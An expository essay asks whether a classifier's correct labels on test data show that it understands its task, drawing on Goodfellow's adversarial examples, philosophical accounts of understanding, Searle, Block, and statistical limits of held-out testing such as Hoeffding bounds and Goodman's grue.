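# Whether a model that labels its training and test data correctly understands the task

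## The claim and the machine-learning terms it uses

Machine-learning researchers usually judge whether a model has learned a task by its score on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they keep out of its training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a high test score does not show that the model understands the task. Their evidence came from image classifiers that labelled test images accurately but made confident mistakes on copies of those images with small, deliberate changes. They stated the claim twice, more strongly in one place than the other, and never defined "understand".

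*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the best-known of these mistakes. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise, computed from the network to change its answer, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Goodfellow pointed out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the website KDnuggets, that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image printed in the paper and exists only in the more precise numbers that the network takes as input.

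The altered panda is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model mislabels it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) used the picture to introduce the subject, and *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprinted it with its percentages.

### Classifiers, test sets and the data manifold

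A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers also give each label a probability, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The standard small dataset is MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). The classifier takes in an image as a list of 784 numbers and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

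The programmer chooses a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets them, so nobody writes the rule that connects images to labels. The procedure runs the classifier on labelled images, measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink that gap. For MNIST, it repeats this many times with 60,000 training images. The gap is measured only on those images and their labels, so it doesn't specify what the classifier should do with an image unlike any of them.

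A classifier with enough parameters could memorise its training images, which is why MNIST also has 10,000 test images. These are a fair check only if they come from the same source as the training images. Researchers describe that source as a data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and labels occur. Some ways of writing a 4 are common, others are rare, and a 4 with a perfect checkerboard behind it practically never occurs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) sets out the standard assumption that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same distribution. According to the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, without some such assumption there would be no reason to expect that a model could learn anything about one distribution from examples of another.

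Write $D$ for the data distribution, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $f$ for the classifier. The quantity that the test score estimates is then

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) = y\,]$$

Each image counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so an image that almost never occurs has very little effect, whatever label the classifier gives it.

That leaves out almost all possible images. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are $256^{784}$ possible images of this size, or about $10^{1888}$, and almost all of them look like static. Images of handwritten digits are a tiny fraction of the total. Someone writing a 4 could tilt it, thicken the stroke or lengthen the stem, and a small change of any of these kinds gives another natural 4. There are perhaps a few dozen such ways to vary it, but the list of pixel values can change in 784 directions, and most of those quickly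 turn the image into noise. So the natural images lie in or near something like a thin, curved sheet in a 784-dimensional space, which is called the data manifold.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this picture to explain that their networks classified correctly only on a thin manifold where the data lie, and misclassified most inputs elsewhere. This would have surprised nobody a few years earlier, when image classifiers got ordinary images wrong too. According to Goodfellow, models began to reach "human-level" scores on several benchmarks in about 2013, and it made sense to ask what such scores didn't measure only after that.

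### The weaker claim and the stronger one

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) concludes in its closing discussion that explaining the training data, or even labelling the test data correctly, "does not imply that our models truly understand the tasks". This means that we cannot infer understanding from accuracy alone, but it leaves open whether some accurate model does understand its task.

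The section on related work goes further. Goodfellow and colleagues write that earlier results by Szegedy and others "suggest" that modern classifiers, even those with excellent test scores, "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. This claim is about the models themselves, and about a whole class of them. They say that the learning algorithms have built a Potemkin village, after the story that Grigory Potemkin put up sham villages to impress Catherine the Great. The classifiers work well on naturally occurring data, but unlikely inputs reveal that they have not learned the concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the term to failures of language models.

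Neither claim means that the fault is permanent. The paper offers a partial repair, finding the troublesome points and training the model on them, but adds that one might instead conclude that these families of models are fundamentally flawed.

### The argument in five steps

Goodfellow and colleagues do not lay their argument out premise by premise. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The model labels the test data correctly.
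2. The model makes confident errors on other inputs whose right label is plain.
3. Whoever understood the task would not err in this way.
4. So the model does not understand the task.
5. So correct labels on test data are not sufficient for understanding.

Step 1 can be checked by measurement, although even a good classifier gets a few test images wrong. Step 2 requires more than measurement, because it needs a right answer for an image that nobody has labelled and that the data distribution almost never produces.

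The usual solution is to change a labelled image slightly and keep its label. If a test image shows a 4, and the change is too small to turn a 4 into anything else, the changed image still shows a 4. According to Goodfellow, researchers study small changes because they would like to test a classifier on every possible image, but know the correct answer for images close to the labelled ones. He calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep the change invisible.

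The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds the same idea into a definition. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$, with perturbation $\delta$, if it meets three conditions:

- the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\delta$;
- $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same meaningful class according to a "ground truth" classifier;
- the classifier under test labels $x$ correctly and $x'$ incorrectly.

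The ground-truth classifier must also label slightly altered images, which lie outside the data distribution. So the definition assumes that these images have a right label, even though the distribution doesn't supply one. This assumption is hard to dispute for the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that when the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its answer because of a difference too small for the camera or file format to record. The assumption becomes easier to dispute as the changes grow.

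The word "confidently" in step 2 also matters, because the 2014 paper is apparently not concerned with mistakes made at low confidence. One of its models was a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The network mislabelled more than half of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. The paper counts this in the network's favour, because the network correctly lowered its confidence on points that it does not "understand" (the quotation marks are in the paper).

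Step 3 is the main philosophical claim, and the 2014 paper does not state it explicitly. Goodfellow came closest to it in his KDnuggets post, where he argued that it must be possible to classify adversarial examples correctly, because people are not confused by them. He reasoned that if our brains made the same kind of mistake, these images would work on us as optical illusions, since an example that fools one model tends to fool others. This gives step 3 some support, because people are the one kind of creature we are confident understands pictures of pandas, and they do not make this error. But it does not establish step 3, because people may avoid the error thanks to their eyesight and not their understanding. In that case, something with different eyes could understand pandas perfectly well and still make the error.

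By 2018 Goodfellow had also stopped treating human perception as the standard. He wrote that people make mistakes and see illusions too, and that errors should be judged against correct behaviour, for which people are the best available approximation in tasks like naming objects. This standard is sensible for engineering, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. If a person can fall for an illusion and still understand what she sees, then some confident errors are compatible with understanding, and a defender of step 3 has to explain how the model's errors differ.

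### What each claim needs

Step 5 is the weaker claim. It needs only one model that meets steps 1 and 4, and that model need not be one of the networks from 2014. A table of memorised answers to the test questions would be enough. So if step 3 were false, the argument from adversarial examples would fail, but step 5 could still be true.

People who cite the claim usually want to make a more useful one, that a test score is poor *evidence* of understanding. One counterexample cannot establish this. If only one accurate model in a thousand lacked understanding, correct labels would not be sufficient for understanding, but they would still be excellent evidence of it. The more useful claim requires steps 2 and 3 to hold for accurate models in general. Goodfellow and colleagues reported confident errors in a wide variety of models, so they had at least the beginnings of a case for step 2.

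The stronger claim needs steps 1 to 4 to hold for modern classifiers as a group, but it does not need step 5. It also needs a further step from "does not understand the task" to "has not learned the concepts that determine the label". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) helps to locate the gap in this argument. If a network had learned all human concepts and only those, such attacks would not be possible. But a network open to these attacks could still have learned some of our concepts alongside others that we do not use, and the paper cites earlier work that reached that conclusion. The paper itself finds that models often fail to learn which features matter most and which play a causal role. That is a serious complaint, but it does not show that models have learned none of the concepts that determine the label.

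### What "does not understand" may mean

On the plainest reading, a model does not understand its task if it computes the wrong function outside the data. The correct way to label images also covers slightly altered pictures of pandas and smudged digits, but the model departs from it as soon as the input leaves the manifold. This reading does not depend on what goes on inside the model. On this reading, understanding also comes in degrees, which fits Goodfellow's hope in the KDnuggets post that work on the problem would give algorithms "a more accurate understanding of the tasks they solve".

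A different complaint is that the model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2016 Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and others released a software library for testing models against adversarial examples and called it cleverhans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans had learned to read social cues from the people around him, and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. The library's documentation uses him as a metaphor for systems that score very high on test data from the training distribution without understanding the underlying task.

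*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) formalizes this idea using the example of a learner trained to detect whether an image contains a fire truck. The intended rule is complicated, while simpler rules may fit the training images equally well and will probably be easier to learn. The paper calls such a rule a "false structure" and defines it as a labelling function together with a list of predicates, one for each label, that are the grounds for applying that label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes the related point that real classifiers tend to use any signal that predicts the label, including signals that people cannot make sense of.

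A model that relies on the wrong grounds often computes the wrong function somewhere, but either fault can occur without the other. A digit classifier might use the same strokes that people do and still give wildly wrong answers on images far from any digit in its training data. A table with the correct label for every one of the $10^{1888}$ possible images would be impossibly large, but it would compute the right function everywhere without using anything about the shape of a 4.

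That table also includes a third reading, on which a system may lack understanding in some richer sense no matter what function it computes. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment illustrates this reading with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of them. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* separates this dispute from the complaint about wrong grounds. It discusses a language model that scored well on a test of argument comprehension by using the presence of words like "not", "is" and "do". The article observes that people can agree such a model understands nothing about argumentation without settling what understanding is.

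Goodfellow and colleagues did not say which of these they meant. The complaint in their closing discussion, about overconfident answers at points outside the data distribution, sounds like a charge that the model computes the wrong function. The phrase "true underlying concepts" sounds more like a charge that it relies on the wrong grounds. The support that step 3 needs depends on which they meant. If understanding a task means computing the right function wherever the right label is plain, then step 3 is close to true by definition, and the panda example is nearly enough to settle the matter. If the charge is wrong grounds, the confident errors are a symptom, and someone has to show that bad grounds explain them better than anything else does. On the richer reading, the errors may be irrelevant, because the same question would arise about a network that nobody could fool.

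## What philosophers say understanding requires

The argument from adversarial examples relies on the assumption that anyone who understood a task would not make the errors that image classifiers make. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is. Philosophers have several detailed answers, although most had scientists and students in mind, not machines.

Philosophers often start by contrasting understanding with knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), you can apparently know that it is raining just by opening your eyes, even if you know very little else about rain. Understanding seems harder to get and seems to involve connecting things. Even to understand why a cup of coffee spilled, you have to connect the spill to something else, such as the knee that jostled the table.

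Most philosophical accounts of understanding are about understanding why something happened, or understanding a whole subject such as quantum mechanics. Labelling photographs is neither, so each account needs some adapting before it applies to a classifier.

### Abilities, connections and dependence

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can infer p from q and, when told that p, identify q as the reason. She can also do both in a similar case that nobody has explained to her, which a student who has only memorized the answer cannot do.

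A digit classifier can infer that an image shows a 4 from the arrangement of strokes that makes it a 4, even when it has never seen that image. But it cannot explain why the image shows a 4, or follow somebody else's explanation. It therefore fails Hills's test, and would fail even if no adversarial example could fool it.

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) also makes an ability central. On his view, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. He argues that the feeling of understanding, the "aha" moment, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A comparable ability with digits might be telling roughly how far the stem of a 4 can bend before it stops being a 4. A classifier's probabilities could reflect some of this ability, but part of Goodfellow's complaint about confident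 errors is that they don't.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information about it. Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) describes understanding as a commitment to a linked body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence and supports further inferences. She allows that body to include useful falsehoods, such as the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist. To understand its task on either view, a classifier would need something like the linked information that pandas are animals, that they have four legs and that gibbons have a different shape. A network might learn some of this while learning to label photographs, but its test score would not measure it.

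Philosophers also disagree about how many of a person's beliefs about a subject must be true for her to understand it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* devotes a section to moderate views, and Kvanvig, for example, allows false beliefs if they are peripheral. This is a problem for the argument from confident errors, whose defenders would have to explain why misreading an image that almost never occurs is more than a peripheral mistake.

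Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who understands something grasps relations among the contents of her own beliefs or relations out in the world, a distinction drawn by Jaegwon Kim. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) defends the second view, arguing that we primarily understand actual causal relationships or, more broadly, how some things make others possible or necessary. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, he describes understanding as grasping what a difference depends on. The difference between a 4 and a 9, for example, depends mostly on the shape of the loop at the top.

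James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains dependence in practical terms. A good explanation lets you say what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular if somebody had intervened. Pandas often appear in photographs with bamboo, so a picture with bamboo is more likely to show a panda. But if someone puts bamboo behind a dog, the picture still shows a dog. Statisticians write $P(\text{panda} \mid \text{bamboo})$ for the probability of a panda among photographs that happen to contain bamboo, and $P(\text{panda} \mid do(\text{bamboo}))$ for the probability of a panda when someone has put the bamboo there. Ordinary training photographs give a classifier direct evidence only about $P(\text{panda} \mid \text{bamboo})$.

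In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes a test for whether a factor makes a difference to an outcome. If a causal model that entails the outcome still entails it after the factor is removed, the factor made no difference. The faint noise that Goodfellow and colleagues added to the panda image changed GoogLeNet's answer, even though it makes no difference to which animal the image shows.

Dependence accounts therefore give good support to the claim that someone who understood would not make this error, because GoogLeNet's answer depends on the noise, which has no bearing on the right answer. These accounts don't support the conclusion that the network has grasped nothing, because its answer may also depend on the animal's shape.

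### Freeborn's account for neural networks

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers an account that he designed to fit neural networks as well as people. It is deliberately thin and assumes nothing about consciousness or a human-like mind. A system understands some property of a target, such as which digit a scrawl shows, insofar as it meets four conditions:

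- it contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- this model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the model's terms with the target's;
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For a digit classifier, the bridge principles include the steps that turn ink into pixel values and the rule that picks the label with the highest score. Freeborn counts these steps as part of the system if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. So if anything understands the task, it is often the whole pipeline and not the trained network alone.

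Much depends on what counts as memorising, and Freeborn explains it by compression. Write $E$ for a set of examples, $H$ for a hypothesis about them, and $L$ for the length in bits of the shortest description. The hypothesis compresses the examples if

$$L(H) + L(E \mid H) < L(E)$$

That is, stating the hypothesis and then whatever it leaves out takes less space than listing everything. One of Freeborn's examples is addition modulo 113, in which you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. Listing the answers to all $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible questions takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule takes one line and leaves nothing out. A lookup table saves no space, so Freeborn treats it as the zero point, where a system can answer perfectly without understanding anything.

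Compression is not enough, because a system can compress accidents of the data. Freeborn therefore also asks for stability. Let $\hat{p}(\omega)$ be the system's answer in situation $\omega$, and let $\pi$ be a change that leaves alone whatever settles the right answer. Then

$$\hat{p}(\omega) \approx \hat{p}(\pi(\omega))$$

should hold across a whole family of such changes. For images, he suggests changes in background or lighting.

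Adversarial examples can show that a model fails this condition for one family of changes. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after noise too faint to see is added, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon. GoogLeNet therefore fails for that kind of change, though it may pass for others. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, which increases with the amount of compression and the range of changes that the system withstands. Failing on invisible noise lowers that degree but doesn't reduce it to zero, so a model that makes this mistake can still understand its task to some extent. Freeborn says that a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs plausibly understands something about what cats and dogs are, even if she can't put it into words.

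His main example of degrees of understanding comes from astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, which gave him a little understanding. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from an inverse-square force. Gauss went further by relating that force to a field that spreads evenly from a point.

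Freeborn also trained small networks. One learned a formula that equals zero on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Its training data were separate points with their values, with no information about holes, but the surface he recovered from the trained network had exactly one hole. He also used Brahe's observations of Mars to build two predictors. One fitted Mars's position in the sky directly to the date. It predicted positions between the observations but gave no orbit. The other was constrained to use an ellipse, and its fitted eccentricity was about 0.096, close to the modern value of about 0.093. Freeborn grants that this result may be largely due to the ellipse he built in.

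The torus result is weaker than it looks because the network only outputs one number for each point. Freeborn ran a separate program on those numbers to answer the question about holes. His conditions exclude analyses that only an investigator performs, but he calls this program the investigator's tool in one note and part of the system in the next.

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that current networks often have real understanding, but in pieces. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the answers, so once a collection of patterns predicts well enough, ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to find one rule behind them. Each pattern then works in its own region of inputs and does little to support the others. A tiny change to an input can move it into another region, and the answer may change abruptly. Freeborn thinks that much human understanding is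 piecemeal too. For example, a physicist who catches a ball has some grasp of how it moves, but she doesn't solve Newton's equations to catch it.

The account may be too generous. A pocket calculator seems to meet all four conditions for understanding addition, but few people would say that it understands addition. Freeborn could accept this result, because he does not claim to analyse the ordinary word "understand". But then his conclusion that networks understand does not contradict anyone who uses the word more strictly.

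He is also unclear about shortcuts, which are rules that label the data at hand correctly but are not the rule the task's designers meant to teach. He says in one place that a model with a shortcut compresses noise and not signal, which suggests that it has no understanding of the task. Elsewhere he lists reliance on such patterns as a form of fractured understanding. Shortcuts are the case that most needs a clear answer if the objection to classifiers is that they use the wrong grounds.

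### Turing's examination and Block's lookup machine

Philosophers have long used lookup tables, Freeborn's zero point, to argue about whether behaviour can prove understanding. Alan Turing made the case for behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He answered the objection that a machine might pass without feeling anything by replying that nobody can check another person's thoughts from the inside either, so we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

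Turing also had understanding in mind when he compared his test to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student really understands a sonnet or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner can choose each question based on the last answer. A fixed test set doesn't let anyone follow up a suspicious answer, so Turing's argument gives little support for relying on test scores. An adversarial attack is closer to the examination he described, because the attacker chooses the input to suit the particular network.

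Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even flawless conversation would not be enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. Their machine takes what the interrogator has typed so far, finds a conversation on the list that begins that way, and prints the next line. It always has a sensible reply, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

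The best reply is that nobody could build this machine. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit of information per letter. At that rate there are roughly $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, plausible passages of only 300 letters, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber used this kind of calculation in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) to argue that no physically possible lookup table could pass a reasonably long test. Any machine that does pass must therefore use some form of compression.

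Block anticipated the objection and answered that the machine only had to be possible in principle. This is a good answer to someone who *defines* intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, since one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But someone who treats good conversation as *evidence* of intelligence only needs to rule out alternatives that could really exist, and Block's machine could not.

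The reply that a lookup table would be too large to exist doesn't work for a test set, though. The 10,000 test images of MNIST take up less than 8 megabytes at one byte per pixel, so a table with the right answer to each of them would fit on a phone. The only safeguard against such a table is the rule that researchers keep test images out of training.

### Searle's room

John Searle introduced the Chinese Room thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself in a room, following a rulebook to match Chinese characters by shape. The characters are meaningless squiggles to him, but the answers he passes out are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

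Searle's argument goes further than Block's. Block's machine fails to understand because of the crude way it finds its answers, and a machine that worked differently might understand. Searle's rulebook can contain any program, even a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If Block is right, we could learn a lot about whether a network understands by looking at how it works, but if Searle is right, no program we found inside it would be enough for understanding.

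The most common response is the systems reply, which holds that the man does not understand Chinese but that the whole system, which includes the rulebook and the paper, does. Freeborn can accommodate this, because on his account a system can understand even if none of its parts understands anything alone.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But a defender of the systems reply can say that the man might be running a process that has capacities he lacks, just as someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could carry out a chess program by hand and beat a good player. The man's ignorance therefore does not settle whether the system understands. This objection blocks Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think that the room understands. Any such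 reason would have to come from the accounts above.

### Consciousness and meaning

Searle argued in 1980 that the symbols in a computer are not *about* anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he added that a state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), David Bourget argues that to grasp a thought is to have a conscious experience with the same content. McSweeney endorses his arguments in *Why Mary Left Her Room* and adds that we grasp something when we match what we merely think about with what an experience presents to us. Her title alludes to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she can match the colour with what she had only been thinking about.

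If understanding requires a conscious experience of what one is thinking about, a classifier without experiences understands nothing, even if it labels every image correctly. De Regt's distinction between the feeling of understanding and understanding itself does not refute this view, because an "aha" feeling is different from a conscious experience of what one is thinking about. Freeborn rejects the requirement. He requires only that changes in the target produce systematic changes in the model, and that the system can use these to make predictions. This disagreement is about what the word "understanding" should cover, so experiments on networks are unlikely to end it.

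Emily Bender and Alexander Koller leave consciousness aside and argue that a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, they define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, and such a system is given only the words. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

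Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words and concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Others focus on reference. Many philosophers think that a speaker's word "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because of the history that connects the speaker's use of the name with his life, whatever the speaker knows about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may inherit their reference in the same way. Even if they do, it would not follow that the model understands much about the things its words refer to.

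Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to the classifiers of 2014, because those networks were trained on labeled photographs, which connected the word "panda" with the look of pandas. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that include more than text.

Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About two-thirds agreed when the model could also learn from images or other kinds of data. The question didn't define "non-trivial sense", so the respondents may have been disagreeing about the word "understand" as much as about the models. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

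### Whether anyone needs the concept

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe three attitudes to the word "understanding". "Anthropomorphisers" apply it freely to language models. "Deflationists", among whom they count Bender and Noam Chomsky, say that we should describe these models only in mathematical or statistical terms. "Indifferentists" think that if the outputs are good, it doesn't matter how the model produced them. Queloz and Beckmann remark that people adopt this last attitude more often than they defend it in print.

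They argue that neither deflationists nor indifferentists can do without the concept of understanding. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust the unexpected diagnosis it proposes. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark won't settle this, since a model could earn that score with shortcuts. She could look at how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she doesn't know yet. So she needs to know something about how the model arrives at its answers.

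Queloz and Beckmann then go through the questions she might ask:

- Does the answer respond to what actually causes the disease? Causal accounts such as Woodward's and Strevens's make this the mark of understanding.
- Would it survive irrelevant changes to the case, and extend to new ones? This is close to what Hills and de Regt require.
- Does the diagnosis fit with the model's other answers about the disease? Kvanvig, Elgin and Grimm emphasise connections of this kind.
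- Has the model found a rule behind the cases it has seen? Here they cite Freeborn, among others.

Whichever question she picks, they conclude, she has brought back some part of the concept of understanding under another name.

The argument works well against indifferentists in the case Queloz and Beckmann chose, but less well in general. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because it had worked for many similar patients. A good track record can justify trust when new cases resemble old ones, and a test score depends on the same assumption. The doctor with the puzzling case can't rely on that assumption, and neither can anyone whose classifier might be attacked.

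The argument seems weaker against deflationists. A doctor deciding whether to trust a blood test may ask whether it responds to the right protein, whether other substances can interfere with it and whether it is reliable for patients like hers. Some of these questions are very close to the ones on the list, but nobody thinks the blood test understands anything. So a deflationist can ask them about a language model and still deny that it understands. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a model's answers can be compared across a whole field of medicine, whereas a blood test has no further answers for its result to cohere with. That is a real difference, and it makes the word "understand" more natural for language models than for blood tests, though not unavoidable.

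Queloz and Beckmann's definition doesn't restore the full concept of understanding either. It requires that an output be produced and controlled by internal mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the domain. They disagree with Freeborn about the word "fractured", since they don't think having several parallel mechanisms is necessarily a defect, but their definition requires about as little as his. The doctor can apply it without first deciding whether the model is conscious or whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right.

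## What a perfect score on a finite test can prove

A high score on a properly run test gives a good estimate of how often the model will be right on new inputs from the same source. Whether the score also shows which rule the model follows is a separate question, and philosophers asked a version of it decades before GoogLeNet.

### The guarantee behind held-out testing

Suppose a digit classifier gets 9,900 of the 10,000 MNIST test images right. Its true accuracy over the whole data distribution may be a little above or below 99%, because a different sample of test images would have given a slightly different score. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far such a score is likely to stray. Write $\hat a$ for the score, $a$ for the true accuracy and $n$ for the number of test images. Hoeffding's inequality, in the two-sided form that *AutoSpec* (2024) gives, then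 becomes

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

So the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of 99%, which means it is at least 97.6%. A perfect score gives a tighter bound. A classifier that mislabels a fraction $p$ of inputs labels all 10,000 test images correctly with probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0003. After a perfect score, we can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier mislabels at most about 3 inputs in 10,000.

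The proof uses no information about how the classifier works. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee by fixing one classifier and treating its result on each test image as an independent random draw, like the toss of a biased coin. The same margin therefore holds for a deep network, a lookup table or a man with a rulebook. This makes held-out testing very useful, but the guarantee can't be used to distinguish between them.

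The classifier must be fixed before it is run on the test images. *When Is Accuracy Evidence* (2026) warns that Hoeffding's bound does not automatically hold when the same sample is used for both training and testing. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of course notes, explains that a guarantee based on training data has to hold simultaneously for every rule the learner might have picked, which makes the guarantee much looser. Applying one such bound from *When Is Accuracy Evidence* to a linear classifier that sorts 784-pixel images into two classes gives a margin of about 79 percentage points, even with 60,000 training images.

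Reusing a test set also weakens the guarantee, though sometimes not by much. If researchers finish a thousand models before they see any scores, the margin that covers all thousand at once is still only about 2.3 points. The margin can become much wider if they use early scores to design later models, as ImageNet researchers did for years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this problem by collecting new images in the same way as the original ones. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which one would not expect if researchers had been tuning their models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected. If they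 were right, even a careful attempt to sample from the same distribution produced images different enough to lower the scores substantially.

### Red circles and blue squares

Now suppose that the data distribution contains only red circles and blue squares. Researchers label the circles 1 and the squares 0, train a classifier on some of the pictures and test it on the rest. At least four rules would get a perfect score:

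| Rule for answering 1 | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is a circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It is red and a circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is red or a circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Red squares have probability zero here, so two classifiers that disagree only about red squares have exactly the same true accuracy, and testing them on a million more images from this distribution would not separate them. Even if one image in 100,000 were a red square, a test of 10,000 images would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

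This is a case of underdetermination, meaning that many different rules fit the known correct answers. The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of features. If the circles are also large and the squares small, 64 ways of labeling the possible inputs agree with the data. With five such features, more than a billion do.

A red square separates "red" from "circle", and adding a blue circle tells all four rules apart. This works because we know colour and shape are the only features the rules could use. Nobody has a complete list of the features a network might use for photographs, so it is much harder to know which questions to ask. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* builds a formal theory around sets of such questions, which it calls keystones.

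It is also unclear what the right answer for the red square is. The researchers may have had circles in mind, but nothing in the data records that. A network that learned "red" has made no mistake that its training could have corrected. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* similarly argues that deep networks can represent functions that resist small changes to an input, but that ordinary training doesn't specify that they should learn one.

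### Goodman's grue

Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman then picked a future time $t$ and invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. But "all emeralds are grue" implies that the emeralds nobody examines until after $t$ are blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this to be true.)

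A held-out test would not distinguish "green" from "grue" either. If we held back half of the examined emeralds, both would score 100% on them, because we examined them all before $t$.

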